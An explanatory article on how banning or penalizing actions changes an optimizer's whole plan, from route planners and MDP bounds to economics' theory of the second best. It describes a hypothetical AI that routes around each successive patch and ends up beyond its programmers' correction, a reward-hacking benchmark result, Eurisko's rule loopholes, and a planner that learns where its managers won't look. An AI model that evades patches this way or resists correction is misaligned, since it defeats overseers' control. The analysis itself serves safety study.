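# How prohibiting specific actions can reshape an optimizer's whole strategy

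## Optimizers, options and bans

An optimizer is any system that picks, from the options open to it, the one that scores highest by some measure. Route planners, chess programs and many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are optimizers. The people who run them often forbid specific actions. For example, a city might close a bridge to trucks, or a software company might block a command. Such a ban rules out one or a few actions and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The optimizer then searches the remaining options. Its new plan may differ from the old one at a single step or at every step, including steps far from the banned action. Engineers who test a system only near the banned action will therefore miss changes elsewhere.

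### A planner and its vocabulary

The parcel company UPS runs a large optimizer of this sort, called ORION. According to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), it gives each of 55,000 American drivers an order of stops every day. A typical driver serves 140 to 160 customers, and ORION looks for a cheap order that still meets the promised delivery times. Exact methods for finding the best order took too long for drivers who leave as soon as their vans are full, so the company's engineers settled for a search that quickly finds a good order instead.

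A planner with one van and one customer illustrates the terms. The northern route takes 10 minutes. It runs from the depot to a mill (2 minutes), then to the west bank of a river (2), over a bridge to the east bank (2) and on to the customer (4). A side road also connects the two banks by an older crossing, but it takes 6 minutes, making the trip 14 minutes. The southern route takes 11 minutes and shares no road with the northern one. It runs from the depot to a quarry (3), then to a school (4) and on to the customer (4). Every road is one-way.

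Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Sutton and Barto set out its parts in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A state is the situation in which a choice arises, here the junction where the van stands. An action is a choice available in that state, here a road out of the junction. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state; on these roads, every action has one certain result. A reward is a number that follows each action, here the negative of the minutes driven, so the quickest route has the highest total. The planner scores its options by that total, which is its objective.

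A policy, or strategy, assigns an action to every state, including states the van never visits. For example, the planner's policy covers the quarry even while the van goes north every day. The value of a state is the total reward expected from there under the best policy. This value is −10 at the depot and −6 at the west bank. The action gap in a state is how much worse the second-best action is than the best. The gap is 1 minute at the depot (south instead of north) and 4 minutes at the west bank (side road instead of bridge).

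*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" more narrowly, to mean only systems that search through possibilities internally, guided by an objective represented inside them. It contrasts these with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, without searching for anything. A route planner counts as an optimizer under either definition. A trained neural network may or may not search internally, and the broader definition leaves that open because a ban acts on the options, however the system chooses among them.

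### Ways to forbid an action

A ban in the strict sense removes particular actions or states and leaves the measure unchanged. A no-left-turn sign is an everyday example. UPS, by contrast, set out to reduce left turns, largely for safety. INFORMS (2016), the professional society for operations research, describes an instruction to minimize them on each driver's route. A left turn is still available under that instruction but counts against the route, so the instruction works as a penalty and changes the measure.

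A ban has no effect if no optimal plan includes the banned action. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that may search, wait or go back to recharge. They leave recharging out of its options when the battery is high, since it "would always be foolish" then.

A blocklist forbids what is listed and permits everything else, like the list of blocked callers on a phone. An allowlist permits only what is listed. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, describe the version found on office computers, where only the listed programs may run. A new program will run under a blocklist that does not include it, but will not run under an allowlist until someone adds it.

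An action mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent (the system that acts) makes its choice, much as graying out a menu item stops a person from selecting it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) explains that in AI systems that learn by trial and error, the mask is applied while the agent calculates its action probabilities.

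A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces those that could lead to a forbidden state. Automatic emergency braking in cars is similar. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) distinguish between shields that give the agent a list of safe actions in advance and shields that let the agent choose and correct only unsafe choices. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also describes shields that step in only when the system would otherwise break its specification. But a shield can rule out more than the forbidden state itself. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must also rule out every state from which the car could no longer stop in time.

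A patch is a fix for one observed fault. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a software patch as a piece of code that repairs a problem in a released program. A phone's security update is a common example. For AI systems, a patch can also be a new rule, a penalty or further training. Only the new rule is strictly a ban, since penalties and training can change what the system scores highly as well as what it may do.

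### Two expectations, both correct

One expectation is that an optimizer will respond to a ban by switching to the permitted plan most like the banned one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives this idea its name. The rival expectation is that the optimizer may do something quite different, because the highest-scoring permitted plan need not resemble the old one.

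Closing the bridge can change the van's whole route or only one turn. With the bridge closed, the northern route by the side road takes 14 minutes and the southern route takes 11, so the planner sends the van south. Every turn changes, starting at the depot, two junctions before the bridge, but the trip takes only one minute longer. If the side road took 2.5 minutes instead of 6, the northern route would take 10.5 minutes. The planner would then keep the van on the northern route and change only the turn at the west bank.

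Closing the bridge adds 4 minutes to the trip onward from the west bank in one version and half a minute in the other. The action gap at the depot is 1 minute, so the closure changes the choice made there only in the first version, where the added time exceeds the gap.

A ban can also lead to changes later in a plan. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), a broken step forces a recheck of every later step that depends on it. If the steps are independent, a randomly chosen break means one recheck. If each of n steps depends on the one before, the average is (n + 1)/2 rechecks, or about 75 for a delivery round of 150 stops where each arrival time depends on the previous one. A recheck may not lead to a change, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on the number of changes than to a forecast of it.

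In experiments with travel planners, the loss of one item led to small revisions from some programs and large ones from others. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that revise an accepted itinerary after one flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. A program that repaired the existing itinerary made one edit and kept about 93% of it. Programs that planned from scratch made about 6.6 edits and kept 65%. These programs were designed to find any itinerary that met the requirements, not the best one or the one closest to the old plan, so their extra edits do not show that a better plan would have been very different.

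*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested a trip planner that does rank its plans. After an attraction closed, replanning from the existing itinerary kept 81% of it, while replanning from scratch kept 35%. After a budget cut, the two methods produced identical plans because the planner re-optimized every decision that drew on the budget. How much of a plan survives can therefore depend on the search's starting point as well as its objective.

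Many real planners also explicitly reward keeping a plan the same. UPS built ORION to keep routes fairly consistent from day to day, and Tewari models this preference as a penalty on each change to a plan. For the van, the southern route is 3 minutes faster than the northern one with its slow side road, so a company that valued the familiar road at more than 3 minutes would keep its van in the north.

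### Four measures of change

The question of how much the ban changed has at least four answers. The table gives them for the two versions of the closed bridge, on the assumption that the company's managers would rather keep vans away from the school. The planner's objective doesn't include that preference.

| Measure | Side road takes 6 minutes | Side road takes 2.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost, by the planner's own objective | 1 minute | 0.5 minute |
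| Share of states where the choice changes | 2 of 6 junctions | 1 of 6 junctions |
| Change in the path actually taken | 4 roads dropped, 3 added | 1 road dropped, 1 added |
| Change in the outcome the designer cares about | the van now passes the school | none |

Value lost is the drop in the score of the best available plan. It is a poor guide to how different the new plan is. If the southern route took 20 minutes instead of 11, closing the bridge would add 4 minutes to the trip and change only one turn. That is a larger loss than in the 11-minute case, even though the route changes less.

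For the share of states, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, supply an exact definition. In each state s they compare the old policy π with the new policy π′ by the probability that has moved between actions:

W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

For a policy that picks a single action in each state, W is 1 where the choice switches and 0 where it does not. The average over states then depends on how the states are weighted. In the first version of the example, a third of the choices change if all six junctions count equally, and half change if only the four junctions on the old route count. The path changes completely either way, because one switch at the depot is enough to send the van down other roads.

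A learned agent's choices can change during training even without a ban. Schaul and colleagues studied agents that learn to play Atari video games and found that the top-ranked action switched in roughly 10% of states after a single learning update. The switching continued late in training, after scores had levelled off. If an agent retrained under a ban changes a tenth of its choices, the ban may therefore not be the cause. Testing this requires comparing it with a second agent retrained without the ban.

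An outside observer sees the change in the path. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, describe the usual way to measure this change, which is to add the number of actions dropped to the number added. The total is 7 for the van sent south and 2 for the van that takes the side road. They also measured how well a new plan kept the commitments other agents relied on, and found that similarity to the old plan was a poor proxy for this. For example, a van can keep most of its route and still miss its most important delivery.

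The fourth measure needs a standard that the optimizer does not use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) introduced a set of small test environments with such a standard. The agent receives a visible reward, while the experimenters score it on a performance function it never observes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a text version. In a task with a shortcut through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Evaluating a ban by the visible score alone could therefore miss its harms or its benefits.

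### One optimizer, mismatched aims, many optimizers

The effect of a ban depends on whose score counts and how many parties are choosing. With one optimizer that shares its designer's objective, a ban can lower the best attainable score but never raise it, because it only removes options. Closing the bridge makes the planner's best route a minute longer, and no closure could make it shorter.

An objective can leave out something the designer wants. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this gap can arise because the designers write down the wrong objective or because training produces a system that pursues a different one. A ban can then help the designer while lowering the optimizer's score, or it can hurt both. If the managers respond to the closed bridge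 by banning the school junction, the van returns to the northern route, which takes 14 minutes, and the managers get what they wanted. But if an unlisted lane past the playground allows an 11.5-minute trip, the planner will take the lane.

When many optimizers share a system, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Drivers who pick their own routes settle, if they settle at all, into an equilibrium, where no driver can arrive sooner by changing only their own route. When the bridge closes, the diverted traffic slows the southern road, and the 11-minute figure no longer holds for anyone. Closing a road can even shorten everybody's trip, which is known as Braess's paradox. A closure can't shorten the lone van's trip, so a finding about traffic does not carry over to a single planner without further argument. Board games also involve more than one optimizer. The two players have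 opposed aims, and a rule may bind one or both of them.

The evidence on how far a ban's effects reach comes from several fields, and each covers only some of the four measures. Proofs about MDPs and road networks cover whole classes of cases, but a real system may violate their assumptions. In games small enough to solve by computer, researchers can compare the best move in every position with and without the ban and count exactly how many positions change. Training experiments show how learned systems respond, though the effects of the ban are mixed with changes that training produces anyway. Traffic counts around closed roads record paths and travel times but not what drivers would have done at junctions they never reached. Records of AI agents working under blocklists are the closest to the practical problem and the least controlled, since the same agent seldom faces the same task with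 and without the ban.

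## What theory says about removing an option from one optimizer

When an optimizer makes a single choice from a list of scored options, a ban can't raise the best attainable score, because it only shortens the list. The ban changes nothing unless it removes the option the optimizer would have picked. In that case, the optimizer picks the next best option and loses the difference between the two scores. With scores of 10, 9 and 2, banning the best option lowers the score by 1.

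Several bans together can cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. If an optimizer's best three options are worth 10, 9 and 2, banning only the 10 reduces the best available value by 1, banning only the 9 reduces it by 0, and banning both reduces it by 8. An engineer who tests each ban separately could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

However, a ban can help an imperfect search reach a higher score. The UPS route planner, which looks for good routes rather than the best one, might find better routes if it had fewer to search.

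These facts don't limit how different the second-best plan can be from the best. For any two plans, however different, we can define a measure that gives one a score of 10, the other 9.99 and every other plan 0. Banning the first plan then moves the optimizer to the second and lowers its score by 0.01.

Only the shape of the score can limit how far the optimizer's choice moves when an option is removed. Suppose the options are speeds, and the score rises steadily to a peak at 60 and falls steadily after it. If a rule forbids all speeds between 55 and 65, the best permitted speed is 55 or 65, because every speed further out scores less. The new choice is right next to the banned range, as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy suggests. If the score has another peak at 30, the optimizer may jump there instead.

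### Choices made step by step

In a Markov decision process, a ban at one state can lower the value of other states, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the ban removes an action at state x. Let V be the value of a state before the ban and V′ its value afterwards. Let γ be the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Finally, let T be the number of steps the old policy takes to get from a state s to x. T may depend on chance, so the bound uses an average, written E:

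V(s) − V′(s) ≤ E[γ^T] · (V(x) − V′(x))

The proof uses a plan that follows the old policy from s until it reaches x, then switches to the best policy that obeys the ban. This plan always obeys the ban, since the old policy could break it only at x. Before x, it earns what the old policy earned. From x onward, it earns V′(x) instead of V(x), and the delay discounts that shortfall by γ^T. Its total loss therefore equals the right-hand side of the bound. The best plan under the ban does at least as well, so its loss is no greater.

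If the old policy never reaches x, γ^T counts as zero and the value of s does not fall. If a trip is sure to end, the planner can also skip discounting (γ = 1), which makes E[γ^T] the probability of reaching x. For example, if a ban lowers the value of a state by 50 and the old policy reaches that state on 2% of trips, the ban lowers the value at the start by at most 1. A ban on a whole state works the same way, with x standing for the states where the ban removes an action. These may be several steps before the banned state if a shield has to act early.

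The bound also limits where choices can change. At a state s other than x, removing the option lowers the value of the old best action by at most the discounted loss and can't raise the value of the runner-up. The choice at s can therefore change only if the action gap there is smaller than the discounted loss (an equal gap can produce a tie). Even then it may not change, because the runner-up may also lead through x and lose just as much.

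A ban can change an optimizer's choice far from the banned action, as this example without discounting illustrates. A robot stands at a fork between two corridors, each five steps long. The left one ends at a door with a reward of 10 behind it, and the right one leads to a reward of 9. The action gap at the fork is 1, so the robot goes left. Now a rule forbids it from going directly through the door, and it has to take a detour to the same reward.

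- If the detour costs 0.5, the left corridor still pays 9.5. The robot goes left as before and changes only what it does at the door.
- If the detour costs 2, the left corridor pays 8. The robot turns right at the fork, five steps before it would have met the ban.

In the second case, the best policy differs from the old one in only two states, the fork and the door, but the robot takes an entirely different path, and a tester watching only the door would never see it.

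Discounting can limit how far back a ban changes the optimizer's choices, but only where the action gap comes from rewards nearer than the banned action. If the loss at x is 2 and the action gap at s is 1, a discount factor of 0.9 rules out a flip more than 6 steps before x, while a factor of 0.99 rules it out only beyond 68 steps. Discounting does not prevent the flip at the fork, because both rewards lie five steps away and shrink by the same factor. With γ = 0.9, the gap there falls from 1 to 0.59 and the loss falls from 2 to 1.18, so the robot still turns right.

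### Keeping the rest of an old plan

An engineer who bans one part of a good plan may need to change the other parts too. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in 1956 with their theory of the second best. If an optimum requires several conditions and one can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be best.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic setting. An optimizer chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ to maximize a score F, subject to a constraint G = 0 on what it can have together. Let Fᵢ be the gain in score from slightly more of quantity i, and Gᵢ the amount of the constraint that this uses up. At the best mix, every quantity satisfies

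Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

In other words, the rate at which one quantity can replace another without changing the score equals the rate at which the constraint lets the optimizer exchange them. Lipsey and Lancaster then forced one of these equations to fail, by setting F₁/Fₙ = k · G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1, and re-solved the problem. Each of the other equations gained a correction factor that is generally not 1. The optimizer could still satisfy the other original equations, but doing so no longer gave the best mix.

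Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, describes their tariff example, in which a small country produces one good and imports two others at fixed prices. With no duties, its consumers would buy the best mix. If the duty on one import can't be changed, the best duty on the other is usually not zero, even though a zero duty would remove one distortion. If the second import is a substitute for both other goods, its best duty lies between zero and the fixed one. If people use the two imports together, like printers and ink, the best policy is to subsidize the second, which encourages people to buy more of the overtaxed first. If they use the second import together with the home-made good, its duty should be higher than the fixed one.

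A ban resembles a cap of zero on some quantity, and Wiens shows that a cap changes fewer of the equations for the optimum than a broken ratio does. A cap adds a term only to the equation for the capped quantity. The equations that link the other quantities stay the same, although the quantities themselves may change a great deal. For example, the best lemonade contains lemon and sugar, but without sugar the best drink may be plain water. The rule to add lemon as long as it improves the drink still holds, but the old amount of lemon is no longer right.

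When a ban removes an action at state x of a Markov decision process, the planner at every other state still picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. Only the future values have changed. An optimizer that recalculates everything will therefore find the best policy the ban allows, judged by its own objective. A person who removes one step by hand and leaves the remaining steps at their old settings runs a greater risk of ending up with a poor plan.

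The old settings are safe if the problem splits into parts that do not affect each other. Wiens calls this a very restrictive assumption for an economy, and Lipsey knows of few real cases, if any. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 for leaving the other settings alone when nobody knows which way to adjust them. He assumed that damage grows faster the further a setting moves from its ideal, so a move in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal move in the right direction does good. Lipsey replies that this assumption can fail. In one standard three-good model, the damage from a rising duty grows faster only up to a point and then more slowly, which reverses Ng's conclusion when the fixed duty is large enough.

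The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that if people describe options by the features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the best achievable option is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. An option can be close in this sense and still require a completely different plan. The delivery van's southern route shares no road with the northern one, but it delivers the same parcel only a minute later.

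### Budgets instead of bans

Some rules limit a total instead of forbidding an action. For example, a company may let its vans use toll roads as long as tolls average no more than $1 a day. Researchers call a problem with such budgets a constrained Markov decision process. The optimizer maximizes expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each budgeted quantity within its limit. Budgets differ from bans in other ways, but loosening a budget, like lifting a ban, can't lower the best attainable score.

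One difference is that the best policy under a budget may have to choose at random. Suppose a van makes one trip a day and can spend an average of $1 a day on tolls. A toll road takes 10 minutes and costs $4, while a free road takes 14 minutes. If the van always makes the same choice, it has to use the free road. If it picks the toll road at random on a quarter of days, it stays within budget and the average trip takes 13 minutes. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) shows that with K budgets, some optimal policy needs at most K such randomizations. With one budget, that means at most one random choice, between two actions in a single state.

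The number K comes from counting equations. The problem is equivalent to a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of (discounted) time the policy spends on each action in each state. The program has one equation for each state and one for each budget, and some optimal solution has no more nonzero unknowns than equations. Every state the policy visits needs at least one action, so this solution has at most one extra action per budget.

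Small changes in a budget often have small effects. If the toll budget rises from $1 to $1.20, the van takes the toll road on 30% of days instead of 25%. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that when there is only one budget, adjusting a single probability in this way keeps the policy optimal over a range of budget sizes. Outside that range, a new action may enter the plan, and the best policy may be "quite far" from the old one even if the budget changes only slightly. A budget that the optimizer does not use up has no effect on the best policy, like a ban on an unused option.

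Under a budget, banning an action in one state can also change what the optimizer does in another, even if no path connects the two. Suppose a van starts each day at a harbor depot or a hill depot, with equal chance, and tolls may again average at most $1 a day. At the harbor, a $2 bridge saves 6 minutes. On the hill, a $2 tunnel saves 4 minutes. The budget covers a toll on half of all days, so the best policy always takes the bridge and never the tunnel. If the city closes the bridge, the van starts using the tunnel on every hill day. Without the budget, the value-loss bound would rule out this change, because a van on the hill never reaches the bridge. The bound's proof fails here because the makeshift plan may overspend.

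For the same reason, the best policy under budgets can depend on where the system starts, whereas under ordinary bans one policy is best from every starting state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Tercan and Ozay, demonstrates this with a simulated pendulum. A motor has to balance the pendulum upright above a water surface, with one budget for time under water and another for energy. They computed the best policy for starts near the top, for starts near the bottom and for evenly spread starts. They then tried each policy on 100 random mixtures of starting states and counted how often it stayed within both budgets and within 0.01 of the best possible score.

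The policy for evenly spread starts succeeded on 51% of the mixtures, the policy for top starts on 33% and the policy for bottom starts on 1%. The top-start policy usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little force and seldom visits other states, so using too much force in those states barely affected its average. The same choices exceeded the budget from other starting points. The bottom-start policy kept to the budgets more often, but it used force too cautiously and scored slightly too low. An engineer who checks a budget from only one starting point can therefore approve a policy that exceeds it from most others.

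### Optimizers that choose softly

So far the optimizer has always picked the option with the highest score. A soft optimizer spreads its choices instead. It picks option a with a probability proportional to

p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where p₀(a) is the option's base probability, r(a) is its reward and β is a temperature. A high temperature keeps the choices close to the base probabilities. As the temperature falls toward zero, the optimizer becomes a hard maximizer.

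In a single choice, a ban only rescales the remaining probabilities. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a rule forbids the most likely one, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, because the ban doesn't change the base probabilities or rewards of those two options. A hard maximizer would switch from always picking its best option to always picking its second best.

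Rescaling can still turn a rare choice into a common one. If the banned option had a probability of 0.99 and the others had 0.009 and 0.001, the others rise to 0.9 and 0.1. The system now picks the least likely option one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand. If that option is dangerous, testing the system before the ban would probably have missed it.

The loss from a ban can also be calculated exactly for a soft optimizer, which maximizes its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choices have moved from the base probabilities. Banning options that it would have chosen with a combined probability of p lowers the best value it can attain by −β · ln(1 − p). With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 for an option with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. A soft optimizer loses something from every ban on an option it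 sometimes uses, while a hard maximizer loses nothing unless the ban removes the option it would have chosen.

In the corridor example, a soft optimizer can choose among three whole plans: left through the door, left by the detour, and right. The table shows the probability of going left at the fork if the three plans have equal base probabilities and β is 1.

| Cost of the detour | Hard maximizer, before and after the ban | Soft optimizer, before and after the ban |
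|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, then 100% | 81%, then 62% |
| 2 | 100%, then 0% | 76%, then 27% |

The soft optimizer partly changes its behavior at the fork in both cases. These figures are for an optimizer that accounts for the ban from the start. A filter that acted only at the door, like one that masks banned tokens in a language model, would leave the choice at the fork unchanged.

### When the effect fades with distance

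In the corridor, the ban's effect carried back to the fork without weakening. Mathematicians have proved that effects fade with distance in some large problems, but the proofs assume conditions that many bans don't meet.

Shin, Anitescu and Zavala (2021), in *Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs*, study problems in which each decision directly affects only its neighbors, such as a heating schedule, where the temperature in one hour affects the next. They prove that changing the data at one point shifts the best decision d steps away by at most a constant times ρ^d, where ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, this limit is about a thousand times smaller ten steps away than at the point of change.

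The theorem applies only when decisions can vary continuously and the change in the data is small enough. The function being minimized must also curve upward around the optimum in every direction the constraints leave open, and none of the active constraints may be redundant. Removing an option is usually not a small change, so the theorem does not cover most bans. It is better suited to a slightly tighter limit, such as a maximum temperature lowered by half a degree. In Shin and colleagues' numerical examples, stronger curvature and more flexible constraints tended to make effects fade faster.

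*Locality in Network Optimization* (Rebeschini and Tatikonda, 2015) examines larger changes. In its model, one planner sends goods through a network at the lowest total cost, and each extra unit on a link costs more than the last. If the amounts entering or leaving at a few junctions change, the effect on distant links shrinks exponentially in networks called expanders, in which every group of junctions has many links to the rest. On grids, which look more like city streets, Rebeschini and Tatikonda expect a slower, polynomial decline, based on simulations and known results for infinite grids. The effect would then be divided by a fixed number each time the distance doubles, rather than at every step. Their theorem keeps all links in place, so it does not cover a closed road. Drivers who pick their own routes raise the separate question of equilibrium.

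When decisions are yes-or-no, removing one option can affect distant decisions as strongly as nearby ones. Suppose an examiner seats candidates in a row of ten seats, and no two may sit next to each other. Each odd-numbered seat used is worth 1.1, and each even-numbered seat used is worth 1. The best plan uses seats 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for a total of 5.5. If seat 1 breaks, keeping the other four gives 4.4, while moving everyone to the even-numbered seats gives 5. The best plan therefore changes at every seat, including seat 10.

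A large difference in value can stop the change from spreading. If seat 5 is worth 3 instead of 1.1, the examiner will want to use it whatever happens to seat 1. After seat 1 breaks, the best plan still uses seats 3, 5, 7 and 9, for a total of 6.3, and only seat 1 changes.

Gamarnik, Goldberg and Weber (2009), in *Correlation Decay in Random Decision Networks*, turn this idea into theorems about networks with random rewards. In one version, each point in the network chooses between two actions. Its own reward for one of them is a random number between −I₁ and I₁, and each combination of choices by two linked points earns a random reward between −I₂ and I₂. Gamarnik and colleagues study how much the best total for the whole network changes when one point switches action, which is that point's action gap. The influence of distant points on this gap dies out exponentially if

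(5I₂ / 2I₁) · (Δ − 1)² < 1

where Δ is the largest number of neighbors any point has. With three neighbors, I₂ has to be less than a tenth of I₁. With four, as on a street grid, it has to be less than about 4% of I₁. Each decision must therefore depend mostly on its own reward and only slightly on its neighbors. Under this condition, an algorithm that looks only at the surroundings of each point finds a nearly optimal plan with high probability.

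They prove a similar result for the seating problem on networks where each seat has at most three neighbors and seat values follow an exponential distribution, which makes large differences common. Exponentially distributed values are no longer enough when seats can have many more neighbors. If distant influences always faded quickly in those networks, a local algorithm could efficiently and closely approximate the average best total on every one of them. No efficient algorithm can do that unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

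## What theory says when designer and agent want different things

The value-loss bound limits how much a ban can lower the agent's own score, but the designer's score can change by much more, in either direction. Suppose a ban lowers the agent's score by L points, and the agent's and designer's scores for the same plan never differ by more than δ. The designer's score then falls by at most L + 2δ, since the two scores can differ by δ on the old plan and by δ the other way on the new one. When δ is small, a ban that barely lowers the agent's score can't lower the designer's score much.

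### Fixing one fault at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, the AI can consider more options, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin. Each later fix leads to a new plan as the AI's options grow.

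| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the official list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Using machines to do so | Paying humans to do so |
| Giving people such drugs against their will, whoever does it | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
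| Persuading people to use drugs | Altering brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates |

By the last step, the AI is too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

A plan X scores well because of its effects, in this case on happiness. A penalty lowers the scores of only some plans with those effects, so the next-best plan may be an X′ that has the same effects but differs from X just enough to escape the penalty. Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes fail in this way.

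Each fix in the story works for a while. After the last one, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and the problem returns only when it can consider more plans. A test run right after a fix would therefore find nothing wrong. Using penalties instead of bans adds another weakness, because an AI that expects heroin to be worth 101 points more than any alternative will accept a 100-point penalty. A strict ban prevents this but leaves the other workarounds available.

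Under this argument, we can expect the new plan to keep the harmful effect, but even the "nearest" alternative may be very different from the original plan. Cocaine is a close substitute for heroin, while an advertising campaign involves different actions and different people.

### When the argument applies

The argument applies when the agent has many options. A designer who forbids the center square in tic-tac-toe can check whether any other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every way of making people happy. The number of fixes programmers need depends heavily on how broad each fix is. Suppose a million harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. The programmers need a million fixes if each removes only the plan they saw, but about 20 if each removes half of the harmful plans that remain.

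In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones. From 1982 on, the organizers made the exchange slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

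For the series to continue, each ban must also be narrower than the fault it targets. A ban on all harmful plans would end the series at once, but such a ban is hard to write. Yudkowsky's example is "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers a very complicated set of molecules. A broad ban can also forbid too much. The programmers in the story, for example, have to word one ban so that it does not close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work from an allowlist of approved strategies and goals instead of a growing blocklist.

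Finally, the objective must stay the same apart from the penalty. Yudkowsky compares two chess programs. One has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless list of forbidden moves. The other is an early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. Removing that reason would stop both moves. Further training might remove such a reason in a modern AI system, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

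A commenter named Paul objects that reasonable researchers won't build a system that maximizes a stated goal minus a list of exceptions, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many other reasons. He sees the argument as a case against that design, not as a problem for AI in general. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably search for the best option over a rich space at some point, even if their designers describe them differently. Both accept the argument's conclusion when its conditions hold, but they disagree about how often that will happen.

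### Learning the lesson behind the fixes

A system could also treat each fix as an example of a more general rule. Suppose the delivery van's managers ban the school road, then the lane past the playground, then the street outside a nursery. A planner that takes these bans literally may drive past the next kindergarten, but one that looks for what they have in common could infer that vans should keep away from children, and avoid the kindergarten before anyone lists it.

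Formally, a literal planner maximizes its reward R subject to the patches P₁, P₂ and P₃, while the learning planner maximizes R subject to a general rule P* that it infers from those patches. Even one patch requires some inference, since a planner has to recognize the school road at night, in snow and during roadworks.

Many rules can fit the same patches. The three bans also fit "avoid narrow streets" and "avoid streets where the managers are watching". A preference for simple rules helps when the intended rule is simpler than its rivals, as "keep away from children" is simpler than a list of addresses. It works against the designer when the simplest explanation of the corrections is a model of the person who makes them. *Nearest unblocked strategy* expresses doubt that any set of examples written by people would cover everything they value. The planner also has to obey the rule it infers.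 If it only predicts what its managers will ban, it can use the prediction to find harmful routes they are likely to miss.

### Banning a harmless option

A designer can sometimes do better by banning options that are harmless. Suppose an agent can choose one of four projects.

| Project | Agent's payoff | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 |
| A′ | 9 | −4 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 8 |

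Without a ban, the agent chooses A. If the designer bans A, the agent switches to A′, which improves the designer's payoff by only 1. If the designer bans both A and A′, the agent chooses B. Banning B as well leads the agent to choose C, and the designer's payoff rises from 3 to 8. Banning B alone changes nothing because the agent still chooses A, so testing each ban separately would again miss their combined effect.

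To get C with a blocklist, the designer has to list every option that the agent prefers to C. This requires knowing all of the agent's options and how it ranks them, though not its exact payoffs. Suppose the designer has overlooked a project D, worth 6.5 to the agent and −20 to the designer. The agent ignores D while B is available but chooses it once B is banned.

An allowlist containing only C avoids this. To write it, the designer must know that C exists but doesn't need to know how the agent ranks the actions. If C is available with probability q, and doing nothing is worth 0, allowing only C yields 8q on average. Allowing only B yields 3 if B is always available, so allowing only C is better if q is above 3/8 and worse if q is below it.

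Armstrong and Vickers (2008) formalize this trade-off in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, starting from merger policy. Suppose one merger would earn a firm 10 and cost consumers 4, and another would earn the firm 6 and benefit consumers by 3. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total gain, the firm proposes the first because it is more profitable, and the total gain is 6. If the authority blocks mergers that harm consumers, the firm proposes the second, and the total gain is 9. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter authority blocks it and forgoes the gain of 6.

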